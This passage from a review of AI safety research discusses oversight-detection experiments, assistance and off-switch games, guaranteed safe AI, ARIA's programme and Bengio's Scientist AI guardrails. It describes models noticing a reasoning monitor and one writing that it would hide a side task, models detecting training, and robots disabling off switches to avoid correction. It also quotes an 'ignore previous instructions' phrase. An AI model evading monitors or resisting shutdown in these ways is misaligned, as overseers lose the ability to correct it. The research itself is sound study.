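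After 8.4 billion tokens of training, a linear probe on the 32-billion-parameter model was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were still at chance. In the finished base model, before any training as a chat assistant, the probe reached 99.1% and the model 89.6%. This agrees with the LawZero study, in which Olmo's answers stayed near chance for most of its initial training and improved only towards the end. But the result depends heavily on where the vector is added. When Rubin and colleagues added it at layer 6 instead of layer 0, the finished model's accuracy was only 37.7%. They had chosen layer 0 after looking at a range of results.

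Their most useful control was a network with random weights. A probe on the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when they shuffled the labels. As in Alain and Bengio's early experiments, some of the information is available before training. A model that locates a change may therefore be using an obvious trace of it, and this ability may not extend to explaining its own reasoning. Rubin and colleagues used different changes and a different question, so theirs is not a direct replication. Nobody outside LawZero appears to have repeated the dropout-and-noise test. LawZero is looking for people to extend the work, and the MATS research training programme offers supervised projects on what causes these abilities, described on its page *LawZero*.

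Some developers use dropout during training and switch it off afterwards. The safety concern is that a model that could detect dropout might be able to tell when it is being trained, and behave well only then. The experiments don't show that this happens. The models answered a direct question about one sentence in an otherwise undisturbed prompt, whereas dropout in training would normally affect the whole text and nobody would ask about it. Many recent models are also trained without dropout. Fornasiere and colleagues propose testing models trained with dropout or noise, which would be much closer to the situation they worry about.

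Two other 2026 experiments listed on Bengio's publication page at Mila study whether models can detect human oversight from what happens during a task. *CIAware-Bench* tests whether a model can tell its own work from work that a monitoring system has partly rewritten. Across eleven leading models, accuracy was low to moderate at the default settings and reached at most 0.87, where 0.5 is chance. *Noticing the Watcher* gave models a main task and a hidden side task, told them that their written reasoning was private, and blocked them whenever a monitor found that reasoning suspicious. In up to 19% of episodes, the most capable models became confident that something was reading their reasoning. In rare cases a model wrote that it would stop mentioning the side task, but every model that did so discussed it openly in the next episode.

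## Theory: assistance games and guaranteed safe AI

The assistance game dates from 2016, so other researchers have had ten years to criticise and build on it. Guaranteed safe AI got its name in 2024, although some of its methods are decades old. Both began as arguments about what would make a machine safe, and experiments came later.

### The assistance game

Designers usually give a machine a goal, which it pursues as well as it can. This goes wrong when the designers state the goal badly. In an example from Russell's textbook, a vacuum robot that is rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by repeatedly dumping and cleaning up the same dirt.

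Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proposed leaving the goal with the human. Their game has two players, a human and a robot, who both receive the same reward

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

where s is the state of the world, a_H and a_R are the two players' actions, and θ stands for what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The robot starts with a probability for each possible value and revises these probabilities as it observes what the human does.

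The assistance game builds on inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a person's goal from their behaviour, which Russell had worked on since 1998. That method assumes the person behaves as if nobody were watching. But someone teaching a robot to make coffee would do better to explain the steps and point out where the spare beans are than to make a cup in silence. In an assistance game, the human gains from teaching because the robot's later actions earn reward for both.

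In an example from the paper, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. Each paperclip is worth θ and each staple 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1. The human makes two items first, and the robot then makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Acting alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.02. If the robot takes this as a sign that θ could be anything above 0.5, it makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the human instead makes one of each, worth 1, a robot that interprets the signal correctly makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human's own items are then worth 0.02 less, but the robot's are worth 4.1 more.

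Alan Fern and colleagues had published a similar model in 2014, in which an assistant must work out a user's hidden goal. They treated the user as part of the environment, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made the human a second player with reasons to teach the assistant. The mathematical change was fairly small, but it gave Russell's group a formal problem of its own, which the group then applied to the question of whether a machine would let people switch it off.

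### The off-switch game

A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to avoid being switched off, even if nobody gave it a survival instinct, because, as Russell put it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examined whether uncertainty about the goal would remove that reason.

The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, but does not know U. It can act without consulting the human, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to either allow it, which yields U, or switch the robot off, which yields 0.

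Suppose, with invented figures, that the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the robot gives a 60% probability to 10. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the human always makes the right decision, waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm. Waiting therefore beats acting by 4. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of confidence, and for a human who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time:

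| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Wait, human never wrong | Wait, human wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 80% | 6.0 | 8.0 | 7.0 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 8.9 |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is never wrong, waiting is always at least as good as acting, whatever the robot believes. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out well or badly. This advantage shrinks as the robot becomes more confident and reaches zero when it is certain. If the human can make mistakes, the advantage becomes negative, and in this example the robot stops waiting once it is less likely to be wrong than the human.

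For waiting to help the robot, the human's decision must also depend on U. If lightning were as likely to strike the robot during a good action as during a bad one, the robot would learn nothing about U from the strike, and waiting for it would never be better than both acting and switching off.

The paper's own model of human error is a little more realistic, because the human makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The human allows the action with probability

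π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β))

where β measures how error-prone the human is. With β at 5, the human allows an action worth 10 about 88% of the time and one worth 50 almost always. If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C)

Here E[π′] is how quickly, on average, the human becomes more likely to allow an action as its value rises, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term favours waiting when the robot is uncertain and the human's decisions track what is good. The second is the loss from being overruled at random. For a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery, the second term is larger, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues agree that such a car should not offer its passenger an off switch.

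To fix this, designers have to match the robot's uncertainty to how much it really doesn't know, which is hard. If they make it extremely uncertain, it will defer to people but be of little use to them, and the loss grows with the number of possible actions.

### Objections from confidence and from error

The best-known objection is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes it as a response by MIRI, the research institute associated with Eliezer Yudkowsky, to Russell's centre at Berkeley. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* starts from an option that the simple game leaves out. The robot can avoid being switched off, study people until it has learned all it can about their goal, and then act on what it has learned.

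This option could be attractive to the robot in the earlier example. A robot that is 60% confident its action is good expects 5 from waiting for a human who is wrong 10% of the time. If it could disable the switch and then find out for certain whether the action is good, it would expect 6, so it would disable the switch whenever the research reduces its payoff by less than 1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's decision about the switch is the robot's only source of information in their model, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch first and learn afterwards.

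If the robot learns what people really want, they lose little by being unable to stop it. The danger is that its designers gave it the wrong range of possible goals, or the wrong rule for learning from behaviour, so that it becomes confident of something false. Arbital concedes that a robot guaranteed to learn the right values would not need an off switch, but people want the switch in case they have made a mistake somewhere else.

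Carey (2017), whose work MIRI supported, gave a numerical example of this worry in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, so the robot calculates that the risky option is worth 2 or 54 and takes it whatever the human says. Faulty code and the bad outcome occur together 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average value. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, nothing the human does can raise the average above zero.

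Adding an off switch to Carey's game changes nothing if the robot decides whether to obey it, because the faulty robot calculates that obeying would be a mistake. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the human can get an average of 0.9 by asking for the safe option and switching off any robot that ignores the request. But a faulty robot will still bypass the switch if it can find a way, and the average then falls below zero again.

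Carey's argument is more damaging than the argument from learning because it doesn't assume very capable machines, and a single wrong sign is enough to cause the failure. The theorem remains true, but it only protects people from a robot that doesn't know what they want, not from one that is wrong about what they want and has no way to find out.

Later theoretical work has mostly narrowed the conditions under which the original result holds. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports a disagreement about whether ignoring a mistaken shutdown order is a useful feature in a robot or a bug. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will obey if four conditions all hold, including that the human never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the robot knows everything the human has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) argues that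 no machine maximising a single stream of reward can meet all the standard criteria for accepting correction. It proposes several rewards in strict order of priority, with safety ahead of the task. This moves away from Russell's hope that uncertainty alone would lead to deference.

### Solving assistance games at scale

The other obstacle was computation. To play an assistance game well, a robot must plan for every goal the human might have and for how the human will respond to each of its actions. The original paper proved that solving these games is much easier than solving most games with hidden information, but still hard. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) described such games as previously intractable and presented a faster method, using the example of a human and a robot preparing a meal. Before 2025, the largest experiments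 had fewer than 20 possible goals.

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) raised that to about 10⁴⁰⁰. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the house. Both gain 1 point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block, and both lose 1 point for each mistake.

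A standard reinforcement-learning method, PPO, failed almost completely. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, so it learned to place hardly any. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated predicting the goal from choosing actions. They extended AlphaZero, the system that mastered chess and Go by simulating sequences of moves. AlphaZero's planning requires the outcome of each move to be known, which is impossible when the goal is hidden. Their version therefore trains a neural network to predict the finished house and the player's next action, and uses those predictions to plan.

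The assistant also needs a model of the human to practise with. Models based on a near-perfect builder finished much too fast, and models trained to copy human play built too slowly because their small errors accumulated. A model that combined imitation with planning worked best and had built 75% of a house on its own after ten minutes, compared with 80% for real players.

These are the results with that simulated human on houses that were not in the training data:

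| Assistant | House completed | Human's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Trained to predict the builder | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Also trained to copy an expert helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| Assistance game | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The assistance-game version also significantly reduced the number of actions with real players. Players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the assistant that copied an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When a player removed one or two misplaced blocks, the assistance-game version often removed the others like them.

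This is good evidence that assistance games can work on problems of realistic complexity, but the experiment measured helpfulness, not obedience. It had no off switch and no situation in which the assistant could gain by bypassing the player. Laidlaw and colleagues tried training the assistant with PPO and rewarding it only for blocks it placed itself. This helped slightly, but they warned that such an assistant might learn to stop the human from building so that it could do the work itself. They did not compare their method with full reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way to train chatbots, because that approach did not suit the game. They describe how to train a language model with an assistance game, using a second model to play the user, but have not done it.

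*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which a human and an assistant play many rounds and the human's preference can change between rounds. It gives the first efficient algorithms guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the total reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share in every game, unless a widely held assumption in computer science is false.

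The shortfall from the 63% mark grows roughly as T^(3/4) over T rounds. Ignoring constants, that is a total of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.1 per round. If the two players agree on a kind of code beforehand, the shortfall grows only as √T, which is a total of 100 over the same 10,000 rounds, or 0.01 per round. The guarantee holds only if the human also follows a prescribed algorithm, which real people are unlikely to do.

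Russell co-wrote both papers, and he and all his co-authors were at Berkeley. The agenda has produced steady work there for a decade and drawn serious criticism from elsewhere. But in 2025 Laidlaw and colleagues still called assistance games a poorly studied way to train AI assistants, which is a modest result for an idea Russell had presented to a wide audience six years earlier.

### Provably safe systems

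In "Provably safe systems" (September 2023), Tegmark and Omohundro start from a different worry, which is that tests can find faults in a system but can't show that there are none. A system cleverer than its testers might also behave well only while they are looking, but a mathematical proof holds however clever the system is.

Formal verification, the use of such proofs for computer programs, remains rare because experts have to write most of each proof by hand. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that AI will soon do that work. People would not have to trust the AI, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. A short program that people understand can check a proof that no person could have written, and reject it if any step is wrong.

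Neural networks are harder to verify because nobody knows how to state what billions of weights do. The paper proposes using interpretability to extract the algorithm a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, which an AI could then prove correct. Tegmark's work founding a new agenda therefore depends on interpretability, the existing agenda he joined. The paper also proposes hardware that runs a program only if the program comes with a valid proof, so that a dangerous system would have no hardware to run on. It ends with a list of challenge problems and invites readers to work on them.

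### World model, specification and verifier

The 2024 paper on guaranteed safe AI, by Dalrymple, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark, Omohundro, Ammann and eleven others, put this proposal and several related ones into a common form. Dalrymple had already set out his own programme in February 2024, and Bengio was working on an early version of what became Scientist AI. Other co-authors came from the existing field of formal verification. The proposals share three components: a world model of how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification of which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in that world model, or at least bounds the probability that it does.

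In a hypothetical example, a water tank holds 100 litres, and a controller decides every minute whether to run a pump.

- **World model:** the pump adds 5 litres a minute when it runs, and between 1 and 3 litres drain away every minute.
- **Specification:** the tank never holds more than 100 litres.
- **Controller:** run the pump if the level is below 90 litres, and otherwise leave it off.

The verifier checks two cases. If the level is below 90, the pump adds 5 litres and at least 1 drains away, so the next level is below 94. If the level is 90 or more, the pump is off and the level falls. A tank that starts below 94 litres therefore stays below 94. The proof covers every pattern of drainage within the stated range, including ones nobody would have thought to test.

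A more complicated controller, such as a neural network, would need a longer argument but the same three components. The specification for an advanced AI would be much harder to write, because nobody has a formula for "do not harm people" comparable to "no more than 100 litres".

### Proofs and the physical world

Andrew Dickson criticised the whole guaranteed safe AI approach in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols, and applies to the physical world only as far as the model is accurate and the starting conditions are measured well enough. In his view, neither is achievable for most of the dangers people worry about.

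The tank has the same weakness. Suppose its sensor reads 12 litres too low. At a true level of 101 litres the controller receives a reading of 89 and keeps the pump running. The tank overflows, although every step of the proof is still valid.

An engineer would answer by including the sensor's error in the world model. If the reading can be wrong by up to 5 litres, the pump may run until the true level is just under 95, and the next level is then below 99. The guarantee still holds, though it would fail for errors above 6 litres. So a proof can use an imperfect model, as long as the model's error margins are wide enough to include the true values. This works for a tank because engineers know how far wrong a sensor is likely to be. Nobody knows the equivalent margin for how millions of people will react to a persuasive chatbot, or how an invented virus would spread through the body, so Dickson's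 argument is much stronger in those cases.

Omohundro and Ammann both disagree with Dickson. The scheme Omohundro proposed with Tegmark relies heavily on purpose-built components, such as chips that won't run unproven code. Designers can make a chip easy to model, which they can't do with a virus, and they then don't need to predict everything a blocked program might have done. But someone must still make sure that the real chip matches the one in the proof, and that nobody has tampered with it or built a different one.

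Ammann states her position most clearly in *Safeguarded AI*, the current plan for the British programme she now directs. The plan describes guarantees that depend on stated assumptions. A guarantee could, for example, set an upper limit on how much more likely a harmful outcome becomes than if the system did nothing. Monitors would check during use whether the world still behaves as the model predicts, and a simpler backup controller could take over. Ammann accepts that as AI takes over the proofs, trust increasingly depends on the specifications and assumptions, which people must then examine with great care.

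Ammann also concedes that verification may have to aim for consistency rather than correctness in fields such as epidemiology and climate science, where causes are uncertain. That is a sensible aim, but it is much weaker than a guarantee that an AI system is safe, so Dickson's main point still holds for the cases that matter most.

### Verified code

The agenda has been tested most on software, where the world model is a small problem because programming languages have exact rules. DafnyBench, the 2024 benchmark by Loughridge, Tegmark and colleagues, contains 782 programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The researchers removed the hints that help the verifier find a proof, such as statements of what stays true each time a loop repeats, and asked language models to put them back. The best model, Claude 3 Opus, succeeded on about 68% of the programs. The verifier could verify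 about 27% of the programs without hints, so only part of the 68% was due to the model.

In September 2025 Bursuc, Tegmark and colleagues published *A Benchmark for Vericoding*, which sets a harder task, in which the model receives only a formal specification and must write both the program and the proof. The benchmark has 12,504 specifications in three languages. Models succeeded on 82% of those in Dafny, 44% in Verus (a verifier for Rust) and 27% in Lean, which mathematicians also use. According to the paper, the best score on the older Dafny task had risen from 68% to 96% in about a year.

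Such rapid progress supports Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would make proofs much easier to produce, but it is weaker evidence that proofs will make AI safe. The programs are mostly short, and people had already written the specifications, so the benchmarks don't test whether a specification describes what anyone wants. They also cover code written by an AI rather than the AI itself. Extracting a verifiable algorithm from a large language model remains a proposal.

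### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The largest test of guaranteed safe AI is a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple designed it and was its first director. He set out the programme's thesis in *Safeguarded AI* (2024), three months before the joint paper.

ARIA's original plan kept powerful AI away from the public. *Technical Area 2, Phase 2* (2025) describes a secure facility in which a contained frontier model would produce narrower AI applications, each with a mathematical guarantee of safety for its particular use. A "gatekeeper" would let through only what had passed verification. ARIA hoped that a few successes in areas such as energy grids and clinical trials would persuade governments that powerful AI should be used only in this way.

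The work had three strands. The first would build the mathematical tools, the second would train AI systems to use them, and the third would apply the results. ARIA planned to give £18 million for the second strand to a single non-profit, and paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals.

In November 2025 ARIA cancelled that strand shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. He thought that general-purpose models would soon acquire most of the necessary skills anyway, and that ARIA would probably have chosen none of the applicants. ARIA moved the £18 million to the tools and widened their purpose from controlling physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. Dalrymple suggested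 a formally verified firewall to protect power grids, water systems and air traffic control as a first demonstration.

In 2026, ARIA dropped the planned second phase of the work on physical applications and redirected that strand to cybersecurity. According to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, the strand was meant to demonstrate a much safer way to offer AI than an open chat service, on the hypothesis that developers might not release high-risk AI openly. ARIA considers that hypothesis falsified. Dalrymple became technical adviser that year, and Ammann took over as director. In her thesis of May 2026, Ammann concedes that international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely, and aims instead to make society more resilient. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

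ARIA stopped paying for specialised AI because ordinary models had become so good at this kind of work, as the founders had predicted. But the same progress left no time for the rest of the plan. The remaining effort is well funded and aims to make verified software cheap to produce. That would be valuable, and it has a good precedent in an earlier programme at the American defence agency DARPA, which showed that verified components, including the core of an operating system, could withstand sustained attack even aboard a helicopter with people in it. Kathleen Fisher, who led that programme, is now ARIA's chief executive.

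ARIA's funding is an imperfect measure of the agenda's influence because Dalrymple and Ammann both co-wrote the 2024 paper, so the programme is partly the founders funding their own agenda. But the money also brought in people who had no part in founding it. The start-up HASH, for example, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. ARIA has also invited teams to attack the verified systems that others build, which should produce better evidence than any benchmark so far.

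The world model is the component furthest from being tested. In May 2026 Ammann was still aiming to deliver a common mathematical language for people and AI agents to describe systems that mix software, physical processes and chance. Her list of open problems includes which risks a specification should permit and who has the right to decide.

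## Theory: Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio proposes a machine with no goal, unlike the machine in an assistance game, which pursues a human's goal without knowing exactly what that goal is. Scientist AI would estimate how likely a statement is to be true, and people or ordinary software would decide what to do with the estimate. He and his collaborators began in 2024 with the narrower problem of judging whether an AI agent's next action is too risky.

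### Bounding the probability of harm

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem of judging whether an action is dangerous to a committee whose members hold different theories about the world, all compatible with the data. One theory is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the others may outvote the one who is right. Always following the most pessimistic member avoids this, but one member with an absurd theory could then block every action.

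They therefore follow the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. Each theory has a posterior probability, which combines how likely it seemed at the start (its prior) with how well it predicted the data. The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. A theory counts as plausible if its own probability is at least a fraction α of the total for itself and every theory ranked above it. Suppose, with invented figures, that there are three theories:

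| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1% |
| B | 30% | 5% |
| C | 10% | 60% |

The average risk, weighted by posterior probability, is 8.1%, so a guardrail that used this average with a 10% limit would allow the action. With α at 0.2, only A and B are plausible, and the guardrail uses a risk of 5%. With α at 0.05, C is also plausible, so the guardrail uses a risk of 60% and blocks the action.

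Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the guardrail never underestimates the true risk, however long it runs. The guarantee is strong but requires a very small α. If the true theory had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, 95% confidence would require α below 0.00005. If the true theory is not on the list, there is no guarantee.

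The method also deals with theories that more data cannot tell apart. As long as the records are accurate, a theory about when harm occurs makes the same predictions as a theory about when someone records harm. With a small enough α, both theories very probably stay plausible, so the guardrail can block the first attempt to tamper with the records if tampering counts as harm.

They tested the idea in a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among ten options and learns how much reward each one gives. If a reward exceeds a threshold, the game explodes and ends, so seeking high rewards conflicts with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, a guardrail with α near zero rejected almost every action, which prevented most explosions but left the agent with little reward. With intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as the simple average.

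The game has 1,024 possible theories with equal priors, so the guarantee provides no assurance unless α is below about 0.001. The guardrail was therefore probably not provably safe at the settings where it was useful.

### Intelligence without goals

In February 2025, Bengio and colleagues expanded the guardrail into a plan for a complete AI system. Today's chatbots first learn to imitate human text, which may teach them human drives such as self-preservation. They then learn to give answers that people approve of, which may teach them to flatter or deceive. The paper treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on a system's intelligence, how far it pursues goals, and what it can do in the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, can be highly intelligent but unable to act. LawZero's 2026 non-technical overview builds on this analysis and proposes increasing a system's intelligence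 while limiting its pursuit of goals and its ability to act.

The 2025 design had a world model that generates theories and an inference machine that uses them to answer questions. Training would have a single correct solution, so more computing power should bring the system closer to it and make it safer. Bengio and colleagues contrast this with evidence that current systems become more prone to deception as they grow.

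The overview describes the system as a generator checked by a neutral estimator. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) assign roughly these roles to an Explainer and a Predictor. The Predictor receives a statement y and some background x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. The Explainer suggests other statements relevant to the answer, but only the Predictor can assign them probabilities.

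Suppose the question is whether a mathematical conjecture is true, and the Predictor's immediate estimate is 60%. The Explainer proposes a sketch of a proof. The Predictor gives the sketch an 80% chance of being correct. It gives the conjecture a 99% chance if the sketch is correct and 50% if it isn't. The new estimate is

0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.892

or about 89%. The system can show people the sketch along with the number. Training penalises probabilities that contradict one another, so an explanation that sounds good but does not support the conclusion should raise the training loss.

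### Separating facts from claims

An ordinary language model learns to continue a text in the style of its author, whether or not the text is true. The Predictor would instead train on data that distinguish facts from people's statements of them. Bengio and colleagues call this contextualisation.

One of their examples is a sentence from the Flat Earth Society's website: "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward at 9.8 m/s²." The training data would record that the society's FAQ stated this in 2025, which is true even though the claim is false. During training, the Explainer must include the claim among the possible explanations of the record. The Predictor therefore has to estimate the probability that the Earth is accelerating upward. This probability should be very low, because the claim conflicts with most of the other data and the society's beliefs explain the record better.

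Only direct measurements, results of computations and proven statements enter the data as facts. Greetings, opinions and most scientific writing enter as things that somebody said. This should also help against instructions hidden in a text, since "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that someone wrote those words.

Most human knowledge would enter as claims, however, so outside mathematics and measurement the Predictor would rarely train on a question about a fact with a known answer. Bengio and colleagues expect it to learn to distinguish facts from claims anyway, because a single fact can explain thousands of claims by different people in different languages. They treat this as an assumption to test, and they specify what contextualisation must achieve without giving a finished algorithm. Their expectation is plausible but unproven. In the experiments on truth directions, probes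 that detected truth well in simple statements often failed on new kinds of statement. The Predictor could similarly fail by learning what reliable sources would say, which would give wrong answers when those sources are wrong.

### Keeping the effects of predictions out of training

A prediction can change the event it is about. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a Brazilian footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then deliberately plays badly. An AI system rewarded when its predictions turn out to be accurate could similarly learn to make them come true.

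Consequence invariance is meant to prevent this. The Predictor trains on a fixed set of data, and training may not reward or select a version because of its answers' effects on the world. This rules out reinforcement learning on real outcomes and choosing between versions by their accuracy after release. A company that kept whichever version its customers liked best would also break the rule. Later events can enter the data for the next version, but only as ordinary records. The Predictor can still forecast the effects of its own answers if someone asks.

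Bengio and colleagues use a simple game to explain why accuracy alone isn't enough. A counter moves one step left or right at each turn. If the predictor announces a probability between 25% and 75% that the counter will move right, that becomes the actual probability. Every announcement in this range is therefore correct. A predictor could steer the counter to position 5 without making an inaccurate prediction, by announcing 75% whenever the counter is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

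The formal definition of consequence invariance exposes this by swapping futures that were equally likely at the start. Here left and right are mirror images, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

Q(right | position z) = 1 − Q(right | position −z)

To pass the test, a predictor that outputs 75% at position 3 must output 25% at −3. The steering predictor outputs 75% at both positions, so it fails. But a predictor that always steers the counter towards 0 passes, because 0 is its own mirror image. The definition therefore excludes steering towards some outcomes but not others, as the paper acknowledges.

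An imperfect predictor will also make lopsided errors by accident, so the paper requires this symmetry only of the training process. It acknowledges that the symmetry is hard to check from outside.

Released predictions can still affect events, so the software around the Predictor searches for one that remains correct after people hear it. Suppose that announcing a probability q that a bank will fail makes the true probability 0.1 + 0.5q. Announcing 10% would make the true probability 15%, but announcing 20% would make it 20%, so that prediction would be correct. In other cases, several predictions may remain correct, and the software then chooses between them by written rules that people can inspect, such as preferring the one with the least predicted harm.

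### The guardrail

To use the Predictor as a guardrail, designers first describe a harmful event. The Predictor estimates the probability of that event if the agent takes the proposed action, and again if it does something safe by default. Bengio and colleagues compare the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

Δ = logit(risk with the action) − logit(risk without it)

The guardrail blocks the action if Δ reaches a limit. With a limit of 1, for example, it blocks any action that multiplies the odds of harm by about 2.7 or more.

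Suppose an AI agent manages a company's servers, and the harmful event is a permanent loss of customer records. The risk is 0.1% if the agent does nothing. These are the results for two proposed actions:

- **Delete old backups:** the risk rises to 1%, so Δ = −4.60 + 6.91 = 2.31, and the guardrail blocks the action.
- **Compress old backups:** the risk rises to 0.12%, so Δ = −6.72 + 6.91 = 0.18 after rounding, and the guardrail allows it.

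The same rule applies to the Predictor's own answers. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to harm, so the system returns no prediction.

A rule based on log-odds can allow surprisingly large increases in risk when the risk is already high. With the same limit of 1, the guardrail would allow an action that raises the risk from 20% to 30%, because Δ is only 0.54. Small increases can also accumulate. If each of 100 actions raised the log-odds by 0.05 and the effects simply added up, the risk would go from 0.1% to about 13% without any single action coming near the limit. Bengio and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest a total risk budget for the deployment, but leave the details to later work.

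This guardrail is less cautious than the one from 2024. It uses the Predictor's single estimate, which approximates an average over theories, and relies on designers to set the limit low enough to allow for errors. For the action in the three-theory example, it would put the risk at about 8% instead of 60%. The single estimate is much easier to compute, but it lacks the earlier guarantee against underestimating the risk.

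### The 2026 safety theorem

Even if the training objective is honest, training could still produce a dangerous predictor on the way to the ideal one. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it with its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a set amount over the whole deployment. They sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training loss, and define two quantities. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the network's weights are random. C is the most that training can multiply this share within a band. The theorem says that at every step of training,

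Pr(the predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million. The proof is short. After training, the dangerous share of every band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands is too. Showing that C and R are small is the hard part, and according to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

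Bengio and colleagues illustrate how small R could be with a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. Seriously harming 100 healthy users might require the guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of them. If 1% of predictors made any given mistake and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all 10,000 mistakes would be 10^(−20,000). The theorem itself does not assume independence.

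However, independence is a poor assumption for neural networks because they generalise. A network that has learned to underestimate emotional manipulation may make the same mistake in thousands of conversations. If one in 1,000 predictors in some band had that fault, and the fault was enough to cause the harm, R would be at least 1 in 1,000. The paper's appendix describes a version of this problem, in which harmful errors line up with common ways for predictors to differ.

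The argument that C is small relies on consequence invariance. Training contains no signal that points towards dangerous predictors, so it could favour them only by accident.

The wider safety argument also needs assumptions that do not appear in the formula:

| Assumption | What follows if it fails |
|---|---|
| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | R is large, so the theorem is still true but offers little reassurance |
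| Training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors | C is large, and if C × R reaches 1 the bound excludes nothing |
| Training ignores the effects of predictions | Training may favour predictors that steer events, which removes the main reason to expect a small C |
| The priors and the data are neutral | Training may succeed in reaching a target that itself leads to harm |
| The ideal predictor would have an adequate guardrail | Even perfect training produces a system that allows harmful sequences of answers |
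| The data contain enough information about the danger | The theorem may count a predictor as safe although it causes harm in the real world |
| Statements about harm mean what people intend | The guardrail estimates the risk of something else |

The assumption about information in the data matters because the theorem measures danger by the ideal predictor's beliefs, which can be wrong. Dickson identified the same gap between model and world in guaranteed safe AI.

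Bengio and colleagues offer a weaker result for readers who doubt that C is small. With unlimited computing power, the trained predictor approaches the ideal one and becomes equally safe. This result doesn't depend on C or R, but it holds only in the limit and doesn't cover any predictor that anyone could train.

Researchers could test the claim about R by searching for dangerous predictors among those with similar loss. If they found many, the claim would be false, but finding none would not prove it. LawZero's announcement that the chance of a dangerous system is "extremely small" under the stated conditions is therefore best understood as a well-argued conjecture. LawZero also says there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety. That may be right about the Predictor, but a guardrail that withholds answers still makes the system somewhat less useful, as it did in the 2024 game.

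### Objections and replies

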